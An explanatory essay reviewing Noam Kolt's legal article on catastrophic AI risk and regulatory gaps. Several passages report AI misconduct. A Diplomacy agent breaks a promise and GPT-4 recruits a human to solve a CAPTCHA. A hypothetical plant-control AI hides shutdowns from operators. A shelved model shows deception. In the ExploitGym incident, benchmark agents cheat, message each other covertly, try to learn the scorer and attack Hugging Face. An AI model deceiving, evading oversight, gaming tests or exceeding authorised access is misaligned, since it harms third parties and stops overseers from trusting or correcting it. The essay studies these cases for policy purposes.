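# Noam Kolt's "Algorithmic Black Swans": the case for regulating catastrophic AI risk

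## What the article argues and what it means by a black swan

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) is an article by the legal scholar Noam Kolt on how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) when the potential harm is large, rare and hard to foresee. Kolt wrote it as a doctoral candidate at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Law and is now at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He starts with ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, which had a hundred million users within two months.

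Other writers cite the article as either "Kolt 2023", the draft, or "Kolt 2024", the printed version. Kolt posted the draft on SSRN, a website where scholars share papers before publication, on March 1, 2023, and last revised it that October. The *Washington University Law Review* printed the article in 2024, in volume 101, beginning at page 1177. Both versions have the same thesis. The dates explain why Kolt treats the European Union's AI Act, his main target, as a bill that had not yet passed.

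Kolt argues that lawmakers in the United States and Europe have concentrated on the immediate harms AI does to individuals, such as biased lending decisions, and have neglected harm to society at large. He wants them to address both. In his account, the neglected harms come from accidents in widely used systems, malicious use, and the slow erosion of institutions. He argues that the law must intervene because companies have too little reason to prevent these harms, and he proposes five principles to guide it, which he calls "algorithmic preparedness".

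### Taleb's definition and Kolt's version

Kolt takes his central term from Nassim Taleb, a former options trader whose book *The Black Swan* appeared in 2007. Europeans had assumed that all swans were white until travellers found black ones in Australia. In the book's prologue, Taleb uses the name for an event with three attributes. It is an outlier, because nothing in the past points convincingly to its possibility; it has an extreme impact; and people afterwards construct explanations that make it look predictable. Such an event can be welcome, and Taleb's examples include the spread of the internet as well as the market crash of 1987.

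Whether an event counts as a black swan also depends on the observer. Taleb writes that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but certainly not for the people who planned them. He thinks the worst mistake his readers make is to look for an "objective Black Swan" that is the same for all observers.

Kolt uses "algorithmic black swan" to mean a high-impact risk to society that arises from the wide adoption of unsafe AI. Besides the cause, this definition differs from Taleb's in three ways. Kolt's black swans are always harmful, they need only be hard to predict rather than completely outside expectation, and they are risks, which exist before anything has gone wrong, rather than events. Legislators need the last change because they could not list in advance what a law against Taleb's black swans should prohibit. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) point out in *Unknowns,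 Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* that nobody can identify a black swan in Taleb's sense until afterwards, because the impact and the after-the-fact explanation are part of the definition.

Three related ideas are easy to confuse with this one, and a roulette example from Faulkner and colleagues helps to separate them. An American wheel has pockets numbered 1 to 36, a 0 and a 00, while a European wheel has no 00. Suppose a gambler will lose her house if 00 comes up.

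If she knows that the wheel is American and fair, she faces a *tail risk*, an unlikely and very costly outcome. She can work out its probability, one in 38, and insure against it. If she knows that somebody has tampered with the wheel but not how, she faces *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight. She can still list every outcome but can no longer attach probabilities to them. John Maynard Keynes's examples of this condition were the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time. If she has only ever seen European wheels, 00 is not on her list, and its arrival is a black swan. It is also a black swan if she has heard of American wheels but wrongly rules out that this is one of them. Europeans made the same mistake with actual black swans, which they had imagined since the Roman poet Juvenal but dismissed as impossible.

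*Unknown unknowns*, a phrase that Donald Rumsfeld made famous as US defence secretary in 2002, are gaps in knowledge that a person does not know she has. Black swans, by contrast, are events. Most unknown unknowns are harmless, and not every black swan comes from one. The gambler, for example, knows that she does not know where the ball will land, but she is mistaken about the places it could land.

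Kolt moves freely among all four. His abstract equates black swans with "catastrophic tail events", a later passage places many large-scale AI risks among the unknown unknowns, and his principle about worst cases relies on Knightian uncertainty. This looseness matters because the remedies differ. An insurer can price a tail risk, but Knightian uncertainty calls for a way of choosing without probabilities. The only defences against an outcome nobody has thought of are to search for it or to build institutions that can withstand any kind of shock, and Taleb recommends robustness over prediction. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, makes the same point about risk analysis, dividing black swans into types because each requires different measures.

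### Three hard cases

Kolt's best-known example of a black swan outside AI is the COVID-19 pandemic, which he lists with the 2008 recession and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Taleb disagrees, and told Bloomberg in March 2020 that the pandemic "was a white swan" (quoted in Mothership's *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic not Black Swan event*, 2020). Kolt acknowledges the disagreement in a footnote citing Bernard Avishai's *The Pandemic Isn't a Black Swan*. In that article, Taleb complains that his term has become "a cliché for any bad thing that surprises us", and Avishai adds that Taleb had predicted a pandemic.

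Taleb is plainly right about the definition. The Conversation's *Coronavirus is significant but is it a true black swan event* notes that the 1918 influenza outbreak killed more people than the First World War, and that health experts had spent years publishing warnings about the next one. The coronavirus pandemic is still relevant to Kolt's argument, because a disaster that experts predicted and governments neglected is exactly what he wants the law to prevent, but it cannot serve as evidence about disasters that nobody predicted.

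Kolt describes the dangers in some detail, including drug-discovery software that designs chemical weapons and an attack on the AI systems that run aviation infrastructure. This raises the difficult question of whether a danger can still be a black swan once somebody has described it in print.

A known risk can still be a black swan for people who have not heard of it or do not believe it. Aven counts "unknown knowns", things that others know and we do not, as one of his types of black swan. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) go further in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, arguing that black swans can occur without any change in the world, because people may treat an unlikely event as impossible and overestimate what they stand to gain. The paper's example is the bank Lehman Brothers, which failed within 72 hours in 2008 although, by the paper's account, only investors' perception of it had changed.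 Kolt argues that AI risks are hard to predict because technological progress is hard to predict. Misperception is a separate source of surprise, and legislators can reduce it by reading the warnings.

Another answer separates the kind of event from the instance. A health ministry can expect a new virus without knowing which virus, where or when. Faulkner and colleagues allow for this when they note that people may be unsure about something quite specific or very vague. In 2019 the experts' list included "a pandemic this decade" but not "this coronavirus, from December". Taleb evidently judges by the kind, since he calls COVID-19 a white swan. Most of Kolt's examples are *grey swans*, a common name for events that people know are possible but assume are unlikely. This is good news for lawmakers because law deals with kinds of events anyway, as when a building code protects against earthquakes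 without a forecast of any particular one.

Of Kolt's examples, slow institutional decay fits the black swan label worst. He includes the gradual damage that AI may do to social and political institutions, for instance when recommendation algorithms push users toward more extreme and so more predictable tastes. This damage doesn't happen at a particular moment, and it isn't a surprise, since Kolt himself writes that people have known for over a decade that AI systems can manipulate preferences. The decline could end in a sudden break, such as an election decided by a small shift in beliefs, but then the label would fit the break, not the decay that caused it. Kolt's argument for legal action depends only on what his cases have in common: they are large, affect society as a whole and are hard to predict precisely.

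### AI abilities appear unpredictably

Kolt begins his argument by stressing that AI systems have gained abilities nobody planned. Researchers build language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, by training them on vast amounts of text, and for years they have improved these models largely by making them bigger. OpenAI trained one such model, GPT-3, to produce English text, but it could also write computer code. Another model failed completely at logic and mathematics problems until researchers trained it for longer, after which it was almost perfect. A chess program picked up the ideas of king safety, threats and mobility at a certain point in its training. Kolt compares such jumps to water freezing.

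Some of the surprises were unpleasant. An agent that Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy promised another player not to attack a territory and then broke the promise. GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep machines out. Kolt adds that today's systems may have other abilities that nobody has found, because people see only the ones they test for.

Abilities that are missing in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones are usually called *emergent*, following Jason Wei and colleagues (2022). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts one of their cases. Small models could not do a set of modular arithmetic problems (the arithmetic of remainders) at all, and accuracy began to rise only once training had used about 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations.

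Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps come from how researchers score the models' answers. Suppose a model must give a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises through 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 3%, then 35%, then 90%. The graph of correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the underlying skill improves steadily.

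*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an extreme case in which the benchmark itself creates the jump. A model's hidden score grows smoothly with its scale $s$, as $z_s = a \log s + b$, and the benchmark records a pass whenever $z_s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The recorded result then jumps from 0 to 1 at $\log s = (\tau - b)/a$, even though the hidden score is still growing smoothly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of reported jumps that disappear under a smoother measure.

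Kolt cites the reply in a footnote but does not discuss it. Three years on, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, the reply's point about the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not all. Since the reply, researchers have found sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the errors on single examples and in models' internal representations. It is still unclear how many changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism inside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also records disagreement about how unpredictable the leaps are, and adds a case that scoring does not obviously explain. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers when people used them in a new way, telling them to work step by step.

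Kolt's premise survives this in a weaker form. A smooth curve gives a regulator warning only if somebody is measuring the right score and knows where on it the danger begins. Many harms also have thresholds of their own. For example, attack software that is 90% of the way to working may do no damage because it can't yet break into the system. But if the underlying skill does grow smoothly, measuring it patiently can give regulators time to respond, and Kolt's claim that abilities emerge "without warning" is too strong. He also moves quickly from surprising abilities to surprising harms. An ability does harm only after somebody deploys or misuses it, and those steps take time and are often visible.

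### More capable systems are not safer by default

Unpredictable abilities would matter less if safety improved along with them. Kolt grants that it sometimes does, but he gives counterexamples. A system that explains physics better can also write more persuasive misinformation, and researchers have found that larger language models are less truthful than smaller ones on certain questions and more likely to repeat users' opinions back to them.

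These stem from what researchers call the *alignment problem*, the challenge of making an AI system reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Kolt uses an imaginary water treatment plant to illustrate two forms of the problem. In the first, the plant's operators ask an AI system to reduce energy use, and it cuts the plant's power altogether. The system does exactly what they asked, but the goal they gave it didn't include keeping the water treatment running. In the second, the system learns to shut facilities down only when the operators won't notice, so they can no longer use their own checks to tell what goal it has learned to pursue.

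Lawyers know a version of this as the principal-agent problem, in which one person acts for another, who has to provide incentives and watch the agent, at some expense. Social scientists know Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Kolt takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell the argument that people always leave something out of a goal, and that a powerful optimiser will often push whatever they left out to an extreme. The water example exaggerates this, since a real engineer would remember the water but might forget something subtler. Energy-saving AI has in fact done well, and Kolt himself cites DeepMind's 2016 report that its system cut the bill for cooling Google's data centres by 40%. A more capable system might also be better at working out what its operators meant. Kolt's evidence supports the modest claim that capability does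 not automatically bring safety. It does not show that capable systems are usually unsafe, so his section title, "Unsafe by Default", suggests more than he has established.

### Markets will not correct this

Companies could still choose to spend what safety costs. Kolt gives two main reasons to expect that they will spend too little.

One is competition. A laboratory that delays a product for further testing may lose customers, prestige and researchers to one that does not. When GPT-3 and then ChatGPT put OpenAI ahead, Google, DeepMind and Meta rushed to catch up. Kolt quotes Allan Dafoe, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who says such races tend to make participants "cut corners" they otherwise would not. In the worst case, the least cautious firms overtake the others. Kolt illustrates the industry's priorities with a 2022 estimate that about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference concerned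 safety.

The other reason is externalities, and it would hold even for a company with no rivals. An *externality* is a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it, such as pollution. Kolt's example is a tool such as GitHub Copilot, which completes code that a programmer has begun. Researchers have found that these tools are more likely to add buggy code when the programmer's code already contains bugs. If the programmer ships the product, an intruder could use the flaw to steal data from customers who have never used the coding tool and may not know that it exists.

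Their chances of recovering the loss from the tool's maker are poor. They would have to trace the flaw back to the tool, and the maker can answer that the programmer should have checked the code. The losses are also scattered. Suppose, with invented figures, that the flaw costs ten million people five dollars each, and that a million dollars of testing would have caught it. By skipping the tests, the maker saves one million dollars while society loses fifty million, and it keeps the savings because nobody goes to court over five dollars. In a black swan, the loss may exceed anything the company or its insurer could pay. The threat of a lawsuit then stops working altogether, because a firm that can lose no more than everything it owns has no financial reason to care whether a very large disaster becomes even larger.

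Kolt doubts that the programmers who pay for these tools could insist on safer ones. Many cannot judge how secure the code is, so they will not pay extra for security, and the makers may not know how to provide it.

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The decision is a counterexample to this part of Kolt's argument if he is read as saying that a leading developer in a race never gives up a product launch for safety.

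It is weaker evidence against the externality argument. According to the same report, the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Paying customers would notice and resent these defects, so a company has commercial reasons to fix them. A model that served its buyers well but endangered everyone else would be a harder test. OpenAI's sacrifice was also fairly short, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

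Calls for a coordinated slowdown fit Kolt's account of competition better. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), The Next Web reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only with adequate safeguards in place. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival laboratory Anthropic, had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could hold talks on safety. People who could comfortably slow down alone would have little need to ask for either. A less flattering reading is that established firms would profit from a slowdown. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that subscribers to several chatbots, who took something like that view, had sued four AI companies that month over an alleged illegal agreement among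 competitors. On both readings, a promise among the companies is a weak substitute for a rule that binds them all.

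## Three kinds of large-scale harm and the gaps in the law

Kolt criticises the Council's draft of the EU's AI Act, which the governments of the member states agreed on December 6, 2022. According to European Sources Online, negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament reached a deal a year later, and the EU published the final Act in its Official Journal on July 12, 2024. Some of his criticisms therefore concern provisions that never became law.

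The basic design of both the draft and the final Act is to sort AI by what people use it for. Both ban a few uses, such as social scoring. Both require record-keeping, human oversight and checks before sale for uses classed as high-risk, such as hiring software and AI in medical devices. Most other uses face light duties or none. Kolt argues that this scheme handles three kinds of large-scale harm badly, and that the American proposals of the time handled them worse.

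### Accidents in general purpose systems

A general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build products on it. Adapting one to summarise journal articles, for example, is cheaper than training a new model. But a defect in the underlying model can pass into every product built on it, so hospitals and banks could make the same mistake at the same time without knowing that their software uses the same model.

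Kolt compares this to a flaw in a widely used software framework that led to the exposure of 143 million consumers' financial records in 2017. The comparison only partly supports him, because those records all came from one company, the credit bureau Equifax, which had failed to install an available fix. The case shows how much harm a flaw in a shared component can do, but not that it can harm many companies at once. Research cited in one of Kolt's footnotes is more relevant to his concern. It shows that an attack that works on one AI model can also work on others, so buying from different suppliers may give less protection than it seems to.

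In the United States, Kolt found only one major regulatory proposal that mentioned general purpose systems, an outline by two senators for licensing them, which had not yet become a bill. The EU's first draft, from 2021, did not mention them either. The Council's draft did, but it imposed duties only on systems that might serve a high-risk use, left out the duty to report serious incidents, and exempted small and medium-sized firms. The law firm Allen & Overy's *Council of the EU adopts an approach on the proposed AI regulation* explains that a later implementing act would determine when the requirements applied. Kolt also cites a milder reading by Alex Engler and Andrea Renda, who thought that practically every general purpose system could serve some high-risk use and would therefore have had duties.

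The draft also exempted providers from the high-risk requirements if their instructions "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses". Suppose a company sells a language model with a notice forbidding all high-risk uses, including screening job applicants. A recruiter uses it for screening anyway, and the model rejects thousands of qualified people. The company would still have been exempt because of the notice. Kolt concludes that such an exclusion would absolve the provider of all responsibility. This is slightly too strong, since he notes in another footnote that a provider who learned of misuse had to take proportionate measures to stop it.

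He also objected to a rule that moved responsibility to anyone who made a "substantial modification" to a system. Large laboratories have safety teams, while the businesses that adapt their models often have nobody who could find or fix a defect.

The adopted Act regulates general purpose models themselves, whatever uses their providers have ruled out. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, providers must document how they trained and tested their models, and must give companies that build on those models enough information to understand their limits. Providers of the most capable models must also try to make them misbehave, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models and their hardware against intruders. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. These duties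 began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine providers for breaking them.

The written exclusion still has a limited effect. If the recruiter turns a general purpose system into a hiring tool, it becomes the legally responsible provider, and the original maker must help by providing information and technical access. The maker can avoid this duty by expressly ruling out high-risk changes in advance. The recruiter would then have to meet the high-risk requirements with little more than the model's standard documentation.

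The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, postponed those requirements to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One stated reason is that the technical standards are late. Kolt had warned that the Act relied on standards that private organisations had not yet written. The Omnibus did not change the main duties on general purpose models.

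The gap Kolt found has largely closed for the companies that build these models, but it remains open for the businesses that adapt them, at least until the end of 2027. The Act also has a gap he did not discuss. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover an accident with a model that its developer never releases.

### Proliferation and misuse

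A system that works perfectly can also do great harm if someone misuses it. Kolt's example is a drug-discovery model that researchers repurposed to design toxic agents. It produced 40,000 designs in six hours. That figure shows how fast the software works, but it is weak evidence of how close anyone came to a weapon, because turning a design into a substance takes materials, equipment and skill.

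Kolt's larger concern is how easily AI spreads. A thief can steal a powerful model by copying a file, and some developers release the file for free. OpenAI kept GPT-4 on its own computers and let customers send it requests, so it could cut off a user who misused the model. Meta released its Llama models more widely, and a developer cannot take back a downloaded copy. Kolt accepts that openness helps science and commerce, but he thinks it also helps criminals.

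Governments control other dangerous technologies much more tightly. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates how commercial aircraft change hands. Laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens have to follow safety levels from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and nuclear materials require a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Kolt found nothing similar for AI. The main American documents barely mentioned misuse, and the Council's draft referred to it in only two of its 85 articles.

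The comparison is a good argument for controlling dangerous AI, but it gives little guidance on how to do it. An inspector can count aircraft and seize uranium, but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Licensing an openly released model would therefore rely almost entirely on checks before release, when officials know least about how people will use it. Mistakenly refusing a licence would also do harm, because it would keep a useful tool from everybody.

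Kolt's sharpest objection is to the draft's exemption for AI developed for "scientific research and development". He points out that whether a system has a commercial use makes no difference to a criminal who wants to misuse it. The Council of the EU's final text still exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the Digital Omnibus did not change this.

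A chatbot on general sale does not qualify for the Act's research exemption, because research is not its only purpose. If it is also among the most capable models, its provider must assess and reduce the risk of misuse. A specialised chemistry tool, the kind of system Kolt uses as his example, may well qualify for the exemption. It also lacks the "significant generality" that would bring it under the rules for general purpose models, so the Act is weakest on this kind of system.

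For openly released models, the gap has narrowed. The Act exempts most of them from the documentation duties, but providers of the most capable ones must still test for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks, as providers of closed models must. The duty to secure a model against intruders also partly addresses Kolt's worry about theft. A gap remains for misuse by governments, because the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort large-scale AI risks by who is accountable for them and treat weapons in the hands of states separately from crime.

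### Slow damage to institutions

Kolt calls the slow erosion of institutions *systemic risk*. His main example is the recommendation algorithm that pushes users toward more extreme tastes, and he takes the explanation from Stuart Russell. Designers typically train the algorithms that choose videos on YouTube or TikTok to maximize clicks. An algorithm can get clicks by showing people what they already like, but it can get more by changing what they like so that their clicks become easier to predict.

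An example with invented figures shows how an algorithm could get more clicks by changing a user's tastes. Suppose a user with broad tastes clicks on 30% of recommendations, or 300 in a thousand. If the algorithm uses the first 200 to push more extreme videos, she clicks on only 20 of them. But if her tastes then narrow and she clicks on half of the remaining 800, the total is 420. Training would favour this strategy even if nobody at the company wanted users to become more extreme.

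The strategy works only if the designers reward the algorithm over many recommendations. If they reward it only for the next click, later gains can't make up for the early losses. Kolt cites research on systems with longer horizons, including a short-video recommender trained to keep users coming back.

Kolt argues that the law fails to address such harm because it originated in product safety, which is mostly about injuries to individual consumers. He quotes an example from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, of a political advertising tool that makes each person slightly less likely to vote. If the tool lowers turnout by one percentage point among two million supporters of a party, the party loses 20,000 votes, which could decide a close election. Yet hardly any of those two million people could show that the tool had injured them. The Council's draft banned manipulation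 only if it was likely to cause somebody "physical or psychological harm", so it would not have covered this case.

Product-safety law doesn't have to focus only on harm to individuals. Critch and Russell compare harms of this kind to traces of lead in food, which nobody notices in a single meal but can slowly damage the mental health of a population. Regulators prevent this by testing food, which is ordinary product-safety work. The testing is possible because chemists can measure lead and doctors know what it does. Nobody has a comparable test for damage to a democracy, and this is a bigger obstacle than the law's focus on individuals.

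The evidence that algorithms cause such damage is mixed. Kolt cites an experiment on 61 million Facebook users, published in 2012, as showing that social media can influence voting. Facebook tested a reminder to vote, and the researchers estimated that it produced about 340,000 extra votes. That is good evidence that tiny effects add up across a large population, but it hardly shows harm to democracy.

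In the same footnote, Kolt points to a *New York Times* report on studies that found smaller political effects. In one, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmically ranked one for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Three months may be too short to detect slow erosion, and the experiment could not show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once.

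In a newer study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models changed people's views, and training them further for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little, which counts against Kolt's expectation that AI will exploit each person's particular vulnerabilities. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Outside an experiment, a chatbot would first have to get people to talk politics with it, so the effect on real elections could be much smaller.

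The adopted Act's ban on manipulation is broader than the draft's. It covers harm to groups as well as individuals, and the harm no longer has to be physical or psychological. But the technique must "appreciably" impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and the harm must be significant, so a tool that nudges each voter by one percentage point would probably fall outside the ban.

The Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but differently from Kolt. In the Act, it covers only risks specific to the most capable general purpose models, and these risks can be sudden. The examples in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage from the Act, include major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and negative effects on democratic processes. A criminal attack on a power grid using a leading model would be a systemic risk under the Act, but Kolt would call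 it misuse. A video recommender that slowly polarises a country is a systemic risk for Kolt but not under the Act, because it is not a general purpose model. A leading chatbot that influences elections fits both meanings.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, does cover the video recommender. It requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their algorithms, in a sense close to Kolt's. He mentions the act only in a footnote, which makes the European gap look wider than it was. The Digital Omnibus has since put the Commission's AI Office in charge of enforcing the AI Act for AI built into these platforms, which the European Union justifies partly by their potential to cause "complex and large societal harms". Europe has therefore narrowed the gap for the biggest platforms, although how well they can assess slow damage depends on the methods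 for measuring it.

Some large-scale harms fit none of Kolt's three categories well, because they come from interactions between systems that each work as intended. In *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, Chiodo and Müller (2025) describe two booksellers who used automatic pricing on Amazon in 2011. One always charged 0.9963 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first's. Each daily round therefore raised the prices by about 27%, until a book about flies cost more than $23 million. Nobody lost anything in that case, but similar loops among trading programs contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. The AI Act mostly places duties on the provider or user of a particular system or model, who can't see all the other systems it will interact with. Chiodo and Müller propose public registers of algorithms as a first step toward closing this gap.

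### Laws outside the AI Act

Two of the other proposals that Kolt examined never became law. One, the EU's AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue. If a company had broken certain duties under the AI Act, a court would have presumed that the breach caused the harm, and judges could have ordered the company to hand over evidence. This might have helped people who lose money through a flaw in an AI coding tool and cannot trace the flaw. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

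Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended. This matters less to Kolt's argument because the bill defined harm as harm to individuals. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights also focused on individuals, with principles such as "You should be protected from abusive data practices". The Blueprint was never binding, and the administration that wrote it also left office in January 2025.

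American states have since passed laws that address catastrophic risk directly. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that an advanced model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish their plans for managing such risks, follow them, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours. The version she negotiated with legislators was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

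These laws narrow the gap in American law for accidents and misuse, but they rely mainly on disclosure. Developers don't need an official to approve their plans before releasing a model. California's definition also leaves out the slow damage that Kolt calls systemic, because it counts only single incidents.

The federal government has moved closer to the licensing that Kolt admired in aviation and nuclear energy, though without a licensing law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing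 System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

If that is right, officials can now stop a dangerous release, which is much of what Kolt found missing. But in early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework. By contrast, a company that wants to handle nuclear material can read the conditions for a licence before it applies.

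## The five principles of algorithmic preparedness

Kolt responds to these gaps with five principles for people who write AI rules. He does not offer a draft law or a complete regulatory scheme, because he thinks AI is still too young a field for rigid rules. A legislature could follow each principle in many ways, so the principles are easy to accept in general, and most of the serious objections concern what happens when they are applied.

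### Anticipation

Kolt's first principle is that AI governance should aim to anticipate and mitigate large-scale harm to society. He argues that prevention is often cheaper than repair and leaves other policy options open. Also, no payment could make up for some losses, such as those from an attack on aviation systems that kills thousands of people and starts a war.

Regulators know least about a technology when they could most easily change it. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and scholars now call it the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, nobody can tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm appears, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

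Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, explains how American agencies fall into this trap. An agency must support a new rule with evidence, weigh its costs and benefits, and answer comments from the companies it wants to regulate. When there is little evidence, the agency waits. Meanwhile the industry grows and gains political influence, which Wansley argues happened with e-cigarettes and fracking. By the time the agency has its evidence, it may have lost its chance to act.

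Kolt's solution is to get information sooner, and he suggests three sources. Officials or their contractors could test the most advanced systems. The law could require developers to audit their own systems and report what they find. It could also protect, and perhaps pay, employees who reveal dangers. The sources complement each other, since an engineer may know about a problem that outside testers would miss and that the company would rather not report.

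In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily set up something close to outside monitoring. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access much like an employee's. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can make them remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

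Redactions can still remove important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, but readers could not check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

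OpenAI's programme looks narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four outside organisations, including METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that another of the four is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised.

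Both arrangements produce information that Kolt wanted policymakers to have, but neither gives a regulator a right to it. The companies granted access voluntarily and can decline to renew it, whereas an inspector with legal powers could keep access even if a company had something to hide.

One can also argue for spending less effort on prediction. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, think it is hopeless to try to quantify risks that nobody can yet ascertain. They would let people try out new technologies, watch closely for harm and prepare to limit the damage. Their tools include kill switches, recalls, stockpiles, back-up systems and rules that make companies set money aside for accidents. Such preparations can help even when nobody foresaw the cause. For example, a stockpile of masks is useful in an epidemic whether the virus came from an animal or from a criminal using an AI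 model.

But trial and error works only if society can recover from the errors. Marchant and Stevens concede that the case for acting beforehand is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible, as are the harms Kolt worries about most. Resilience also needs some foresight, because somebody has to install the kill switch before the system fails. The two views therefore differ mainly over how to divide money and attention between prevention and recovery.

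### Diversification

The second principle is to use a portfolio of diverse and uncorrelated regulatory strategies. One way to diversify is to regulate the whole *AI value chain*, from chips and computing power through research and development to deployment and use. Chip makers and cloud companies could vet their customers. Governments could use taxes or subsidies to make developers spend more on safety. Developers could offer "structured access" to their models, as OpenAI did by keeping GPT-4 on its own computers.

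Kolt argues that existing efforts focus on deployment and neglect the dangers of research and development. He points out that several companies had agreed on good practice for releasing language models, but none had publicly agreed on safety protocols for building them. A public database collected incidents involving AI already in use, but there was no equivalent database for incidents inside laboratories.

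The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a good test of this claim. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which AI agents must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they shared a software repository with other agents, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. They began using the repository to post messages to one another.

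Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the main motive was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. The agents ran on several models, including one that OpenAI had not released.

The case supports Kolt because a test inside a laboratory led to a break-in at an outside company, and a rule that applied only when a developer put a model on the market would have come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that outside auditors who tested only finished models could not have caught the break-in. The missing database still did not fully exist either. The Decoder reported in August that METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or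 faking results, and was asking companies to track such incidents systematically.

Kolt also wants safeguards that do not all fail for the same reason. If each of three safeguards fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together only $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of the time. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they fail together 10% of the time, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. Even if a single cause disables all three only 1% of the time, and the remaining failures are independent, the joint failure rate is about 1.1%, more than ten times the rate for fully independent safeguards.

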